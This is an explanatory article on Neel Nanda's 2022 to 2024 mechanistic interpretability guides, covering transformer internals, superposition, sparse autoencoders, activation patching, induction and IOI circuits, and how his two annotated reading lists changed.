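# Neel Nanda's guides to mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2024: the glossary and the two annotated reading lists

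## What the guides describe, and when they were written

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights (the numbers set by training) and the values it computes internally on each input. Training produces a network that does a task well, but no explanation of how it does it. Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, compares the work to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. Between October 2022 and July 2024, Nanda wrote three guides for people who wanted to enter the field.

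Nanda posted the first guide, a reading list titled *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* (the 2022 list), on 18 October 2022. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (the glossary) followed on 21 December. Both dates come from Nanda's index of posts. In July 2024 Nanda rewrote the reading list as *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (the 2024 list), and the old page now has a notice directing readers to the new one.

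Nanda had worked on Chris Olah's team at the AI company Anthropic, but was independent when he wrote the two 2022 guides. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him that February as about to join DeepMind, and he was working there by the time of the 2024 list.

When Nanda wrote the glossary, the field's terms and results were scattered across papers that he thought were mostly well written, but that nobody had designed as introductions. The 2022 reading list addressed the same problem. Nanda had learned a lot from hearing other researchers' unfiltered opinions of papers, and wanted to make some of his own public. By 2024 the number of papers had also become a problem, and the 2024 list is for readers with limited time who want to catch up quickly. Academic surveys were only starting to appear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) complained that the most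 accessible introductions were still scattered in blog or list format, and cited posts by Nanda among them.

All three guides are easier to follow with a handful of ideas already in place.

### A transformer in one pass

The guides deal mainly with transformer language models, and the glossary's account is based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose smallest version is a common test subject. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each text position that every later layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads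 and then through its MLP layer.

Only attention heads move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. It then maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head draws from, while the values determine what information it moves. In Nanda's example, "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at "in" puts nearly all its weight on "Tower", where earlier layers have already worked out that the tower is in Paris, and copies that information to "in".

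The MLP layer processes each position separately. One matrix expands the stream vector to 3,072 numbers, a non-linear function acts on each of them, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768 numbers. The 3,072 units in the middle are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

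Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

final stream = token vector + position vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

The logits are very nearly a linear function of that sum (a normalisation step makes it slightly nonlinear). A researcher can therefore split the score for "Paris" into one contribution per component and see which heads or neurons raised it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this way of decomposing a transformer, and both reading lists recommend the paper.

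### Features and circuits

Researchers may know that a certain head raised the score for "Paris" without knowing what information the head used. They call such information a "feature". Nanda defines a feature as a property of the input, or of some part of it, and calls the idea "fuzzy and non-rigorous". He explains it mainly through examples: this text is Python code, this text is a Bible verse, this token is the last one in "Eiffel Tower". In practice, researchers use the word for properties that the network actually represents internally and that hold across many inputs.

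Others have tried to define "feature" more strictly, without much agreement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude, for instance, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might pick up before chemists do. The third, which they had in mind when writing, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and they allow that some features may never make sense to a person.

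A circuit is a part of a network that computes later features from earlier ones in an understandable way. Nanda also calls this term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined". One standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that produces the word "Mary" after text such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Roughly speaking, its 26 attention heads detect the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the remaining name.

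### Superposition

Researchers usually work on the assumption that a network stores each feature as its own direction in the space of possible activations. An activation is a value, usually a vector, that the network computes on the way from input to output. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that direction. This is a natural guess, since networks mostly multiply and add.

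Language models mostly do not give each feature its own neuron, though that would be the most convenient arrangement. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) mentioned one that fires for poetry, card games and poker. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the activation has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another.

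A small case shows both why this can work and how it fails. Take an activation with two dimensions and three features, at 120 degrees to each other:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 2. The activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two −1s are interference. But if the next step is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the result is (2, 0, 0), the correct strengths of the three features.

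If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) + (−1, √3) = (1, √3). The dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the reading is (1, 1, 0). The correct reading is (2, 2, 0), so each feature has cancelled half of the other. If all three features are active at strength 2, the vectors add up to zero and the reading is (0, 0, 0).

The arrangement is useful when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active about 2.9% of the time and two or more only about 0.03% of the time. The network represents a third feature in two dimensions and makes an error on roughly 1% of the inputs where any feature is active. If each feature were active half the time, errors would be far too frequent for the arrangement to be worthwhile.

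Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements arise through training alone. Their toy model compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs it as x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with a loss that weights each feature's squared error by its importance. In one experiment, the model had five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

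The toy model is still in use. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies it with all features equally important, and describes a regime in which some features overlap and others are not represented.

Real networks have many more than two dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension. A crude argument that networks must use these directions is that GPT-2 Small has to fit 50,000 vocabulary items into a residual stream 768 numbers wide. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks, and in 2024 Nanda still described superposition as the field's best guess.

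### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, then looking at neurons one at a time is a poor way to find features, and a researcher needs some way to recover the directions themselves. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is one answer. It is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself frozen. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses what is now common notation for its two steps. With ReLU as the activation function, they are:

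f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x' = W_d f + b_d

Here x is an activation from the model. The first line, the encoder, converts it into a longer list f of unit strengths, none of them negative. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the columns of W_d in the proportions that f gives. Those columns are the candidate feature directions, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. Training minimises

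|x − x'|² + λ|f|₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the unit strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Both terms are necessary. If the loss were only the penalty, the best solution would be to switch every unit off. If it were only the reconstruction error, an SAE with twice as many units as x has dimensions could give each coordinate one unit for its positive part and one for its negative part, which would rebuild x perfectly and reveal nothing. The SAE could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every column of W_d and halving every strength in f. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by normalising the dictionary vectors (the columns of W_d).

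The three-feature example shows why it is sensible to prefer sparsity. The activation (1, √3), which the simple reading got wrong, is 2 of feature 1 plus 2 of feature 2. Because the three directions sum to zero, it is also 3 of feature 1 plus 3 of feature 2 plus 1 of feature 3, and there are infinitely many other combinations like this. The correct one has the smallest total of all the non-negative combinations, so a preference for small totals would select it, though a single ReLU layer is too simple to do that search exactly, even in this example. The preference gives the wrong answer when all three features are active together.

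The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has no term for interpretability. In the 2024 list, Nanda acknowledges that the method relies on the hope that a network trained only for sparsity will have units a person can interpret. The 2022 list had no section on sparse autoencoders, but by July 2024 they were the focus of Nanda's team.

### Activation patching

A direction that looks meaningful may still play no part in what the model does, so researchers test it by intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is to delete a component and see what breaks, but the result can have several explanations. Suppose researchers want to find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. If deleting a head stops the model from answering "basketball", the head may have held that fact, or it may have held "this is about sports" or "this is in English".

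Activation patching gets around this with two prompts that differ only in the point of interest:

1. Run the model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "Babe Ruth plays the sport of", but at one chosen place, say the output of one layer at the position of "Ruth", overwrite the activation with the one saved at "Jordan".
3. Compare the logits for "basketball" and "baseball" with those of an ordinary run on the Babe Ruth prompt.

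Both prompts are in English and about sports, so the swap doesn't change either fact. As an invented example, the "basketball" logit minus the "baseball" logit might be 3 on the Jordan prompt and −3 on the Ruth prompt. If the patched run gives 2, that one activation has carried over most of the difference. If it gives −3, the information that separates Jordan from Ruth in the answer did not pass through that activation. Repeating the test over layers and positions maps where the information is.

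The method has several names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, which helps explain why newcomers wanted a glossary. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, describes it as using two prompts and three forward passes, counting the ordinary run on the second prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying from the Jordan run into the Ruth run tests whether an activation is enough to produce "basketball", while copying the other way tests whether the original activation is necessary for that answer. If the answer requires two heads together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If one of the two heads is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, and breaking only one does nothing. Real models have some backup heads that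 become more active when another head fails. In one study they restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look minor.

A positive result also covers only the difference between the chosen prompts. The Jordan and Ruth pair cannot locate what makes the model answer with a sport, since both runs share it. Patching one site at a time can also miss effects that depend on several sites together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised class of interactions. When the connections are affine (a linear map plus a constant), single-site patching cannot detect 30% of the class's dimensions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

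## How the December 2022 glossary works

Nanda intended *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* for two uses. Readers can look up unfamiliar terms they meet in papers, and newcomers can read it from start to finish as "a map to the field". The second use accounts for much of the length. Nanda often digresses from a definition into a long tangent on intuition or context, and advises readers to skim these tangents when bored and move on when confused.

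The glossary has six parts:

1. Mechanistic interpretability: features, circuits, superposition, neighbouring fields, and some linear algebra
2. Machine learning: loss functions, optimisers, how models change during training
3. Transformers: every component, with its dimensions and variants
4. Transformer circuits: the main findings about language models
5. Techniques, including software
6. Notable models

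Parts 2 and 3 cover general deep learning background, including the Adam optimiser, tokenisation, dropout and scaling laws. Nanda includes them because he thinks nobody can reverse-engineer a system without understanding its components in detail. The findings about language models start in part 4. The order suits looking things up better than reading straight through, since part 1 discusses ReLUs and superposition before part 2 explains what an activation or a neuron is. Someone new to machine learning would do better to start with part 2.

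### What an entry contains

The entry on "logit difference" is typical. It defines the term as the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens, for example "Paris" and "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Then it explains why a researcher would measure that instead of a probability. Writing z for a logit, the log probability of a token is

log p(Paris) = z(Paris) − log Σ exp(z)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The same sum appears in log p(Rome), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

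log p(Paris) − log p(Rome) = z(Paris) − z(Rome)

The logit difference is therefore close to what training optimises, but it is still a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a researcher can split it among the model's components. Anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as recognising that the sentence needs a city, cancels out.

Nanda cautions that a model might favour "Rome" simply because the word is common. Averaging with a mirrored prompt, "The Colosseum is in", cancels that bias. He also calls the measure a "really good metric" and links to example code.

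Nanda is blunter in other entries. He says he hates rotary position encoding, a popular way to tell a model where each token is, and recommends not digging very hard into one published score for how strongly two heads interact. His cautions are often the most useful part. Under "ablation", the practice of deleting an activation to see what breaks, he points out that setting an activation to zero can be misleading if its normal range is 100 to 102, because later layers may rely on it as a constant. Replacing an activation with its average can also fail if the normal values lie on a circle, because their average is the centre, a value the activation never takes.

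### Two kinds of superposition

The entries on superposition mostly summarise the toy-model research, but Nanda adds a distinction of his own. "Bottleneck superposition" occurs in activations that sit between linear maps, such as the residual stream, where the network is only storing features. He finds this unsurprising because so many vocabulary items have to share the stream. "Neuron superposition" occurs inside an MLP layer, when the network computes with more features than it has neurons. His intuition is that this is harder, because changing one feature disturbs others in messy ways through the neurons they share, but he says he has no idea whether it is harder for real models in practice.

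He also gives a simpler case than the three features at 120 degrees, in which two features share one direction, one as its positive half and the other as its negative half. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, exactly one is present about 2% of the time and both only 0.01% of the time. The arrangement therefore fails on about one in 200 of the inputs where either feature appears. Nanda guesses that this is the geometric pattern from the toy models most likely to appear in real networks.

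The glossary also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which are often confused. A neuron is "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things, but that does not prove superposition. A layer might have exactly as many features as neurons but store them along directions that do not line up with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though no two features interfere.

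### Where a head looks and what it copies

Part 4 teaches readers to see an attention head as two separate mechanisms, an idea from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Let x be a matrix with one row per text position, each row being the residual stream vector there. Up to a constant scale,

scores = (x W_Q)(x W_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵀ

If A is the matrix of attention weights that the head derives from these scores, its output is

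output = A x W_V W_O = A x W_OV, where W_OV = W_V W_O

The first product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines which positions the head attends to, and the second, W_OV, determines what it copies from them. The head's behavior depends only on these products. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K, for example, changes nothing, so Nanda doubts that individual queries and keys mean much by themselves.

The glossary mixes two conventions here, which may confuse readers who check the algebra. It gives the first product as W_Qᵀ W_K, the form that Elhage and colleagues use for column vectors, but defines queries and keys for row vectors. GPT-2 Small's row-vector matrices are 768 by 64, so this product is a 64 by 64 matrix, which cannot act on the 768-dimensional residual stream. Nanda apologises nearby that the paper and the code follow opposite conventions.

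The split causes errors in small models. Elhage and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer without MLPs amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams" such as "keep … in mind". Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Once the head attends to "keep", what it copies depends on "keep" alone, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers often saw errors of this kind.

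### The induction circuit

Two heads in different layers can do something that no skip-trigram can. Take a text that contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Potter" attends one position back and adds to the stream at "Potter" the information that the preceding token is "Harry".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Harry" has a query that matches any position marked as coming after "Harry". It therefore attends to "Potter".
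3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the logit for "Potter" as the next token.

At the same position, the head's key uses what the previous-token head added, while its value uses the token itself. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. Nanda considers the circuit "pretty conclusive proof" that networks are more than clouds of statistical correlations.

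One layer is not enough because attention compares positions in pairs. Before the first layer, the residual stream at "Potter" contains only that token and its position. A first-layer head can compare the second "Harry" with "Potter", but nothing at "Potter" yet shows which token came before it.

Nanda writes that the behaviour "fundamentally requires" two heads working in sequence. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a more exact version of this claim, which rules out small one-layer models. For a one-layer transformer to do the task on inputs of length n, the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can do it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows like log n.

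Their proof uses two people who each know half of the input. Alice knows a string of k bits, and Bob knows which one he wants. They interleave Alice's bits with Bob's tokens, which are all 0 except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and put another question mark at the end. Solving the induction task at the final position then reveals that bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at that position is a weighted average, to which Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens contribute separately. Alice can therefore summarise her contribution in a short message, and Bob can finish the calculation. But the message has to work whichever bit Bob wants, so it needs at least k bits, and a small model's summary would be shorter than that. The argument fails for two layers because the first has already mixed neighbouring tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also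 enough when the head has to match several preceding tokens instead of one.

Proving that a circuit can do a task does not show that trained models do it exactly that way. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the textbook account on a two-layer model without MLPs, using a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that are irrelevant under a hypothesis with activations from another text, and measures how much performance remains. Scrambling the induction heads entirely raised the loss on selected tokens from 0.160 to 0.213. Keeping only the connections in the textbook account recovered 35% of that difference, while a refined account recovered 86%. The refined account let the heads match on the last three tokens instead of one, and included other first-layer heads that mostly attend to copies of the current token.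 Nanda mentions that real models learn looser forms of induction, but the Harry Potter story alone gives a simplified picture even of a tiny model.

The glossary's largest claim about these heads is that they are "crucial to in-context learning", meaning a model's ability to use text from much earlier to predict the next token. Nanda told AXRP that by early 2023 researchers had found them in every transformer they had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters, except one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues, including Nanda, had been more careful about what the heads do. They had strong causal evidence in small attention-only models, but mainly correlations in large ones.

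Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later disabled heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot learning, using prompts with ten worked examples of a task, and found that it depended mainly on "function vector" heads, which encode the task as a whole. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads hurt about as little as disabling random heads. On the older measure, how much prediction improves from early to late in a text, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models grew. The glossary's claim about induction heads therefore holds up fairly well under its own definition of in-context learning, but less well for few-shot learning, which it treats as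 an instance of the same thing and also attributes to induction heads.

### The IOI circuit and the streetlight objection

The earlier example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", is a case of indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small does it. They worked backwards from the output, replacing a head's activation with the one from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along its direct routes to one chosen later component. They found 26 heads in seven classes:

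| Class | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous token | word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" from one position back |
| Induction | second "John" | Use that information to mark the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
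| Name mover | final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

The name movers copy any earlier name by default, and other heads stop them from copying the repeated one. Nanda had expected the model to learn to boost the correct name. The negative name movers are odder still, since they make the task harder. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

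The circuit's discoverers acknowledged gaps in their account. The circuit fails their hardest completeness tests. It also covers only attention heads, even though the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed.

The glossary also discusses an objection to the whole enterprise, which Nanda calls "streetlight interpretability". The objection is that researchers picked a toy problem because it was easy to interpret, like someone who searches for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Nanda agrees that the task was cherry-picked, and he expects others to be notably harder. But he replies that nobody knew beforehand that even this task would be tractable or that researchers would learn so much from it, and that several barriers he had predicted for the field turned out not to exist. He says the task was easy because it has a logical solution, templates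 generate endless examples, there are two answers to compare, swapping one name reverses the correct answer, and the grammar is common enough for a model to devote parameters to it.

This is a good defence of having done the work, but it gives little reason to expect the same success on tasks without those conveniences. Nanda notes that there was not yet much data on whether the circuit generalises even to other models. Researchers have kept using IOI in GPT-2 Small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does so partly because the answer is a single token and the templates vary in controlled ways.

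Nanda ranks working out the algorithm from the weights as the "gold-standard" of evidence. He considers interventions such as activation patching a bit less rigorous but still strong evidence when done well, and they scale much better to messy real models. In the IOI work, for example, interventions reliably show that the S-inhibition heads' output suppresses the name movers' attention to "John", but not which feature carries the signal. The induction results complicate the ranking somewhat, because researchers had worked out that circuit partly from weights but needed an intervention to show how much the simple explanation leaves out.

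### A map of the field in December 2022

The techniques part is closely tied to TransformerLens, Nanda's Python library for mechanistic interpretability. The library loads open models such as GPT-2, saves their internal activations and lets the user edit them during a run. Nanda recommends using it to implement the techniques. For readers who feel overwhelmed, he names two favourites, activation patching and direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into one contribution per component. The glossary also uses the library's variable names, such as d_model for the width of the residual stream, so readers learn some of the code along with the vocabulary. The library was still in use in 2025, when Yin and Steinhardt scored induction heads with it.

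The glossary has no entry for sparse autoencoders. The closest is a line on sparse coding, the mathematics of writing vectors as combinations of a few items from an oversized set. A whole section covers SoLU, an activation function from Anthropic that was meant to make the neurons themselves easier to interpret. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by a softmax taken across the layer, so one strongly active neuron suppresses the rest. Models with SoLU performed about as well as ordinary ones, and more of their neurons seemed to respond to a single thing. But performance dropped sharply without an extra normalisation step after SoLU, and Anthropic's researchers suspected that features were getting through that step as small values spread over many neurons. Nanda judged SoLU an improvement, though not a very significant one. In late 2022, changing the architecture to make neurons interpretable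 was still a leading idea.

The glossary lists linear probes under "Non-MI Techniques", with saliency maps and principal component analysis. The short entry describes collecting inputs with and without some property, then training a linear map on one activation to tell them apart, which gives a candidate direction for that property. Nanda introduces the whole group as less central and outside his main expertise. By 2025, he had reversed this placement in his advice to newcomers.

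The models in part 6 are mostly ones that TransformerLens could load. They include GPT-2, its open replication GPT-Neo, Meta's OPT series, and Pythia, a family with many saved checkpoints for studying training. None is a chat assistant. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, is listed with a warning that TransformerLens could not yet split a model across several graphics processors. Nanda also trained 12 toy models with one to four layers, some without MLPs, some with ordinary MLPs and some with SoLU. He hoped they would contain circuits that also exist in far larger models, like the induction heads found in two-layer models.

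## What changed between the 2022 and 2024 reading lists

In both reading lists, Nanda advises readers on which papers to read and how to read them. A full annotation gives the main takeaway, the parts to "deeply engage with", the parts to skim or skip, and his opinion. For *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he wants readers to study the residual stream, attention heads and induction heads closely, and to skip the eigenvalues and tensor products, which he thinks offer the least insight for the effort. The wording of this advice is nearly identical in both lists. For many papers new to the second list, he writes a paragraph or two of commentary instead of a full annotation, and he suggests that reading his summaries may be about as good as skimming the papers.

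The 2022 list is organized by priority, in four tiers: what the field is, its key concepts, further reading, and a bonus tier. A beginner can start at the top and stop anywhere. The 2024 list is organized by topic: foundations, superposition, sparse autoencoders, activation patching, narrow circuits (the components behind one specific task), "paper back-and-forths", and a bonus section. Bold type marks the papers to read first. Nanda advises reading all the summaries, noting what seems exciting, and going deep there. That suits someone looking for a research project better than someone who wants an ordered introduction to the field.

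### What moved

| Paper or group | 2022 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Top tier | Only entry under foundations |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Top tier | First entry under superposition |
| *Zoom In* | Top tier | Absent |
| Curve circuits | Second tier | Absent |
| Induction heads | Second tier | Bonus |
| Grokking | Third tier | Bonus |
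| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Third tier | Narrow circuits |
| ROME | Third tier | Back-and-forths, as a flawed paper |
| Feature visualisation | Third tier | Absent |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | Third tier | Bonus |
| General surveys | Bonus tier | Absent |
| Sparse autoencoders | No section | Eight papers |

The placement of *Toy Models* is the one on Nanda's own site. Forum copies of the 2022 list have it in the second tier.

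Most of the work missing from the 2024 list is about image models. *Zoom In*, an essay from 2020, argued that networks contain understandable features connected into understandable circuits, and in 2022 Nanda wanted newcomers to read all of it. He called the curve circuits work his "gold standard". In that work, researchers figured out how a family of neurons detects curves, wrote the weights of replacement neurons by hand, put them into the network and compared its performance. Even in 2022, he warned that many of the techniques would not carry over to other models. By 2024 he said he favoured recent work close to the research frontier.

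In 2022, Nanda gave readers of *Zoom In* a useful exercise, which was to think about what the world would look like if the paper's claims were false and what evidence might change their minds. The 2024 list drops the paper and has no such exercise about the field's basic assumptions, although the back-and-forths do something similar for individual papers.

The induction heads and grokking papers fell for a different reason. Nanda says nothing important in the field has properly built on either, and he points out that the idea of induction heads came from the earlier *Mathematical Framework* anyway. Grokking is when a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Nanda had explained a case of it by reverse-engineering a tiny model that does modular addition, and he still calls the results "gorgeous".

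Nanda also describes work on narrow circuits, in the style of the IOI paper, as very popular in 2023 and somewhat out of fashion by mid-2024, and he sees little value in more manual studies of small models. One entry does show that the approach can scale. Researchers at DeepMind used it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to find how the model turns a known answer into the right letter on a multiple-choice question. The work was slow, and they found oddities such as heads that move an answer's label only if the answer is correct and the label is C.

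Activation patching, which in 2022 came up mainly as the best part of the ROME paper, now has six entries of its own. Several are about making it cheaper. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed mostly at Anthropic, estimates the effect of copying a component's activation from prompt A into prompt B as

(a_A − a_B) · g_B

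where a_A and a_B are the activations on the two prompts, and g_B is the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation on prompt B. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. The estimate is linear, so it can fail where the model is not. If an attention weight is already close to one, for example, its gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might shift it a lot. Nanda admits that his post did little to test the approximation, and points readers to a later DeepMind paper that tests it properly and handles this case better.

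Nanda had planned some of these changes in a note he added to the 2022 list, which names 15 papers he wanted to include. The note says that six months had passed since the list, which cannot be right, because some of the papers came out in October 2023, a year after it. Ten of the 15 reached the 2024 list, including all nine he had assigned to the top three tiers but only one of the six he had meant for the bonus tier, a study of how GPT-2 compares years. Of the eight papers in the 2024 list's sparse autoencoder section, the note names only *Towards Monosemanticity*.

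### ROME and Othello

In each back-and-forth, later work found a subtle flaw in an exciting paper. Nanda thinks reading these exchanges is good training, because an elegant hypothesis can look well supported and still be wrong.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a method for changing a fact in a language model, such as making it say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In 2022 Nanda called the ROME paper a strong contender for his favourite interpretability paper not by Chris Olah, mainly for its use of activation patching, and told readers to skim the parts on editing. In 2024 he focused on the editing instead, describing the method and asking readers to find the flaw. He wrote his own answer in a simple letter-substitution cipher.

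The method changes one weight matrix W in an MLP layer by adding a matrix of rank one, u vᵀ. For an incoming vector k, the layer's output becomes

W k + (v · k) u

The vector v makes the second term large when the text is about the Eiffel Tower, and an optimiser chooses u so that the model answers "Rome". This objective doesn't require the edit to remove "Paris". Suppose the logits are 10 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome". Raising "Rome" to 15 gives the desired answer but leaves "Paris" at 10. Nanda argues that ROME inserts a new fact that overrides the old one, whereas a real edit would delete the old fact first.

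This explains two later findings on the list. Peter Hase and colleagues found that a layer's importance under patching did not predict how well an edit there would work. An edit only needs a layer that can detect the Eiffel Tower, so its success is poor evidence that the original fact was stored there. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Julia Persson and colleagues found that the new fact could show up in unrelated sentences. After an edit to the Louvre's location, the model completed "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in" with "Rome". Nanda suspects that the inserted vector also makes later attention heads attend more to the landmark's name.

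A related trap affects researchers who use optimisation to find a direction to patch. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues, working in Nanda's MATS programme, showed that such a direction can be a mixture of two useless ones. Suppose one direction tracks the feature but affects nothing, while another would affect the output but never varies. On these two axes, let prompt A be at (1, 0) and prompt B at (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 moves B to

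(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the output and makes the diagonal look like where the model stores the feature. But in normal use, the model never sends the feature through the diagonal. The researchers found such pairs of directions throughout real models.

In the Othello case, the flaw was in a negative result. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict moves in the board game, using randomly generated legal games. They found that the model tracked the state of the board, but that only non-linear probes could read that state. This seemed to count against the idea that networks store features as directions. Nanda then found that linear probes work if they are trained to detect "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

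The choice affects what a linear probe can read. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The piece is black exactly when s × p = 1. If the model stores s as a direction, a linear probe can read it, but the probe can't compute the piece's color from s and p because no linear function of them gives their product. Nanda also changed the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic in these directions. He considers the episode good evidence for linear features because the idea survived a serious attempt to refute it.

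### Nanda's own papers, and objections from readers

Nanda warns that he "shamelessly" recommends his own work in the 2024 list and apologises for probably not labelling all of it. He labels about 16 of the 41 entries as his own, his team's or his MATS mentees'. The true count is at least 18, since he also co-wrote the *Mathematical Framework* and induction heads papers. Half of the sparse autoencoder papers come from his team or mentees. The 2022 list favoured Chris Olah's work instead, recommending "everything else Chris Olah has ever written", and its only conflict-of-interest note was for Nanda's work on grokking.

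It is hard to say how much of this is favouritism. Nanda supervised a lot of the field's work in those years, and he knew those papers better than he knew other people's. But a newcomer who follows the list closely will learn the field largely from one group's perspective.

Readers also challenged particular entries. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought the *Mathematical Framework* was wrong to say that one-layer transformers are equivalent to skip-trigrams, and that many people believed more about induction heads than the evidence supported. He also doubted that a model should be treated as a sum of separate paths, because the softmax makes the attention on one token depend on the scores of all the others, so the same pair of tokens can have a strong effect in one sentence and a weak one in another. Nanda agreed that the paper overclaims somewhat and added a caveat, but kept it at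 the top because it teaches good ways to think about a transformer's parts. Shlegeris replied that readers should still know the idealised induction algorithm "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". The causal scrubbing results on induction heads partly support him.

Jason Gross objected to Nanda's description of the grokking paper as the most, and perhaps only, truly rigorous reverse-engineering work. Gross named three other candidates, including one of his own. Nanda changed the wording to "one of the most" and linked to Gross's comment, but said he didn't know the other papers well enough to recommend them. When another reader suggested one of the same papers, Nanda called it nice but below his bar for important work, and added that fewer than half the papers on his list met that bar.

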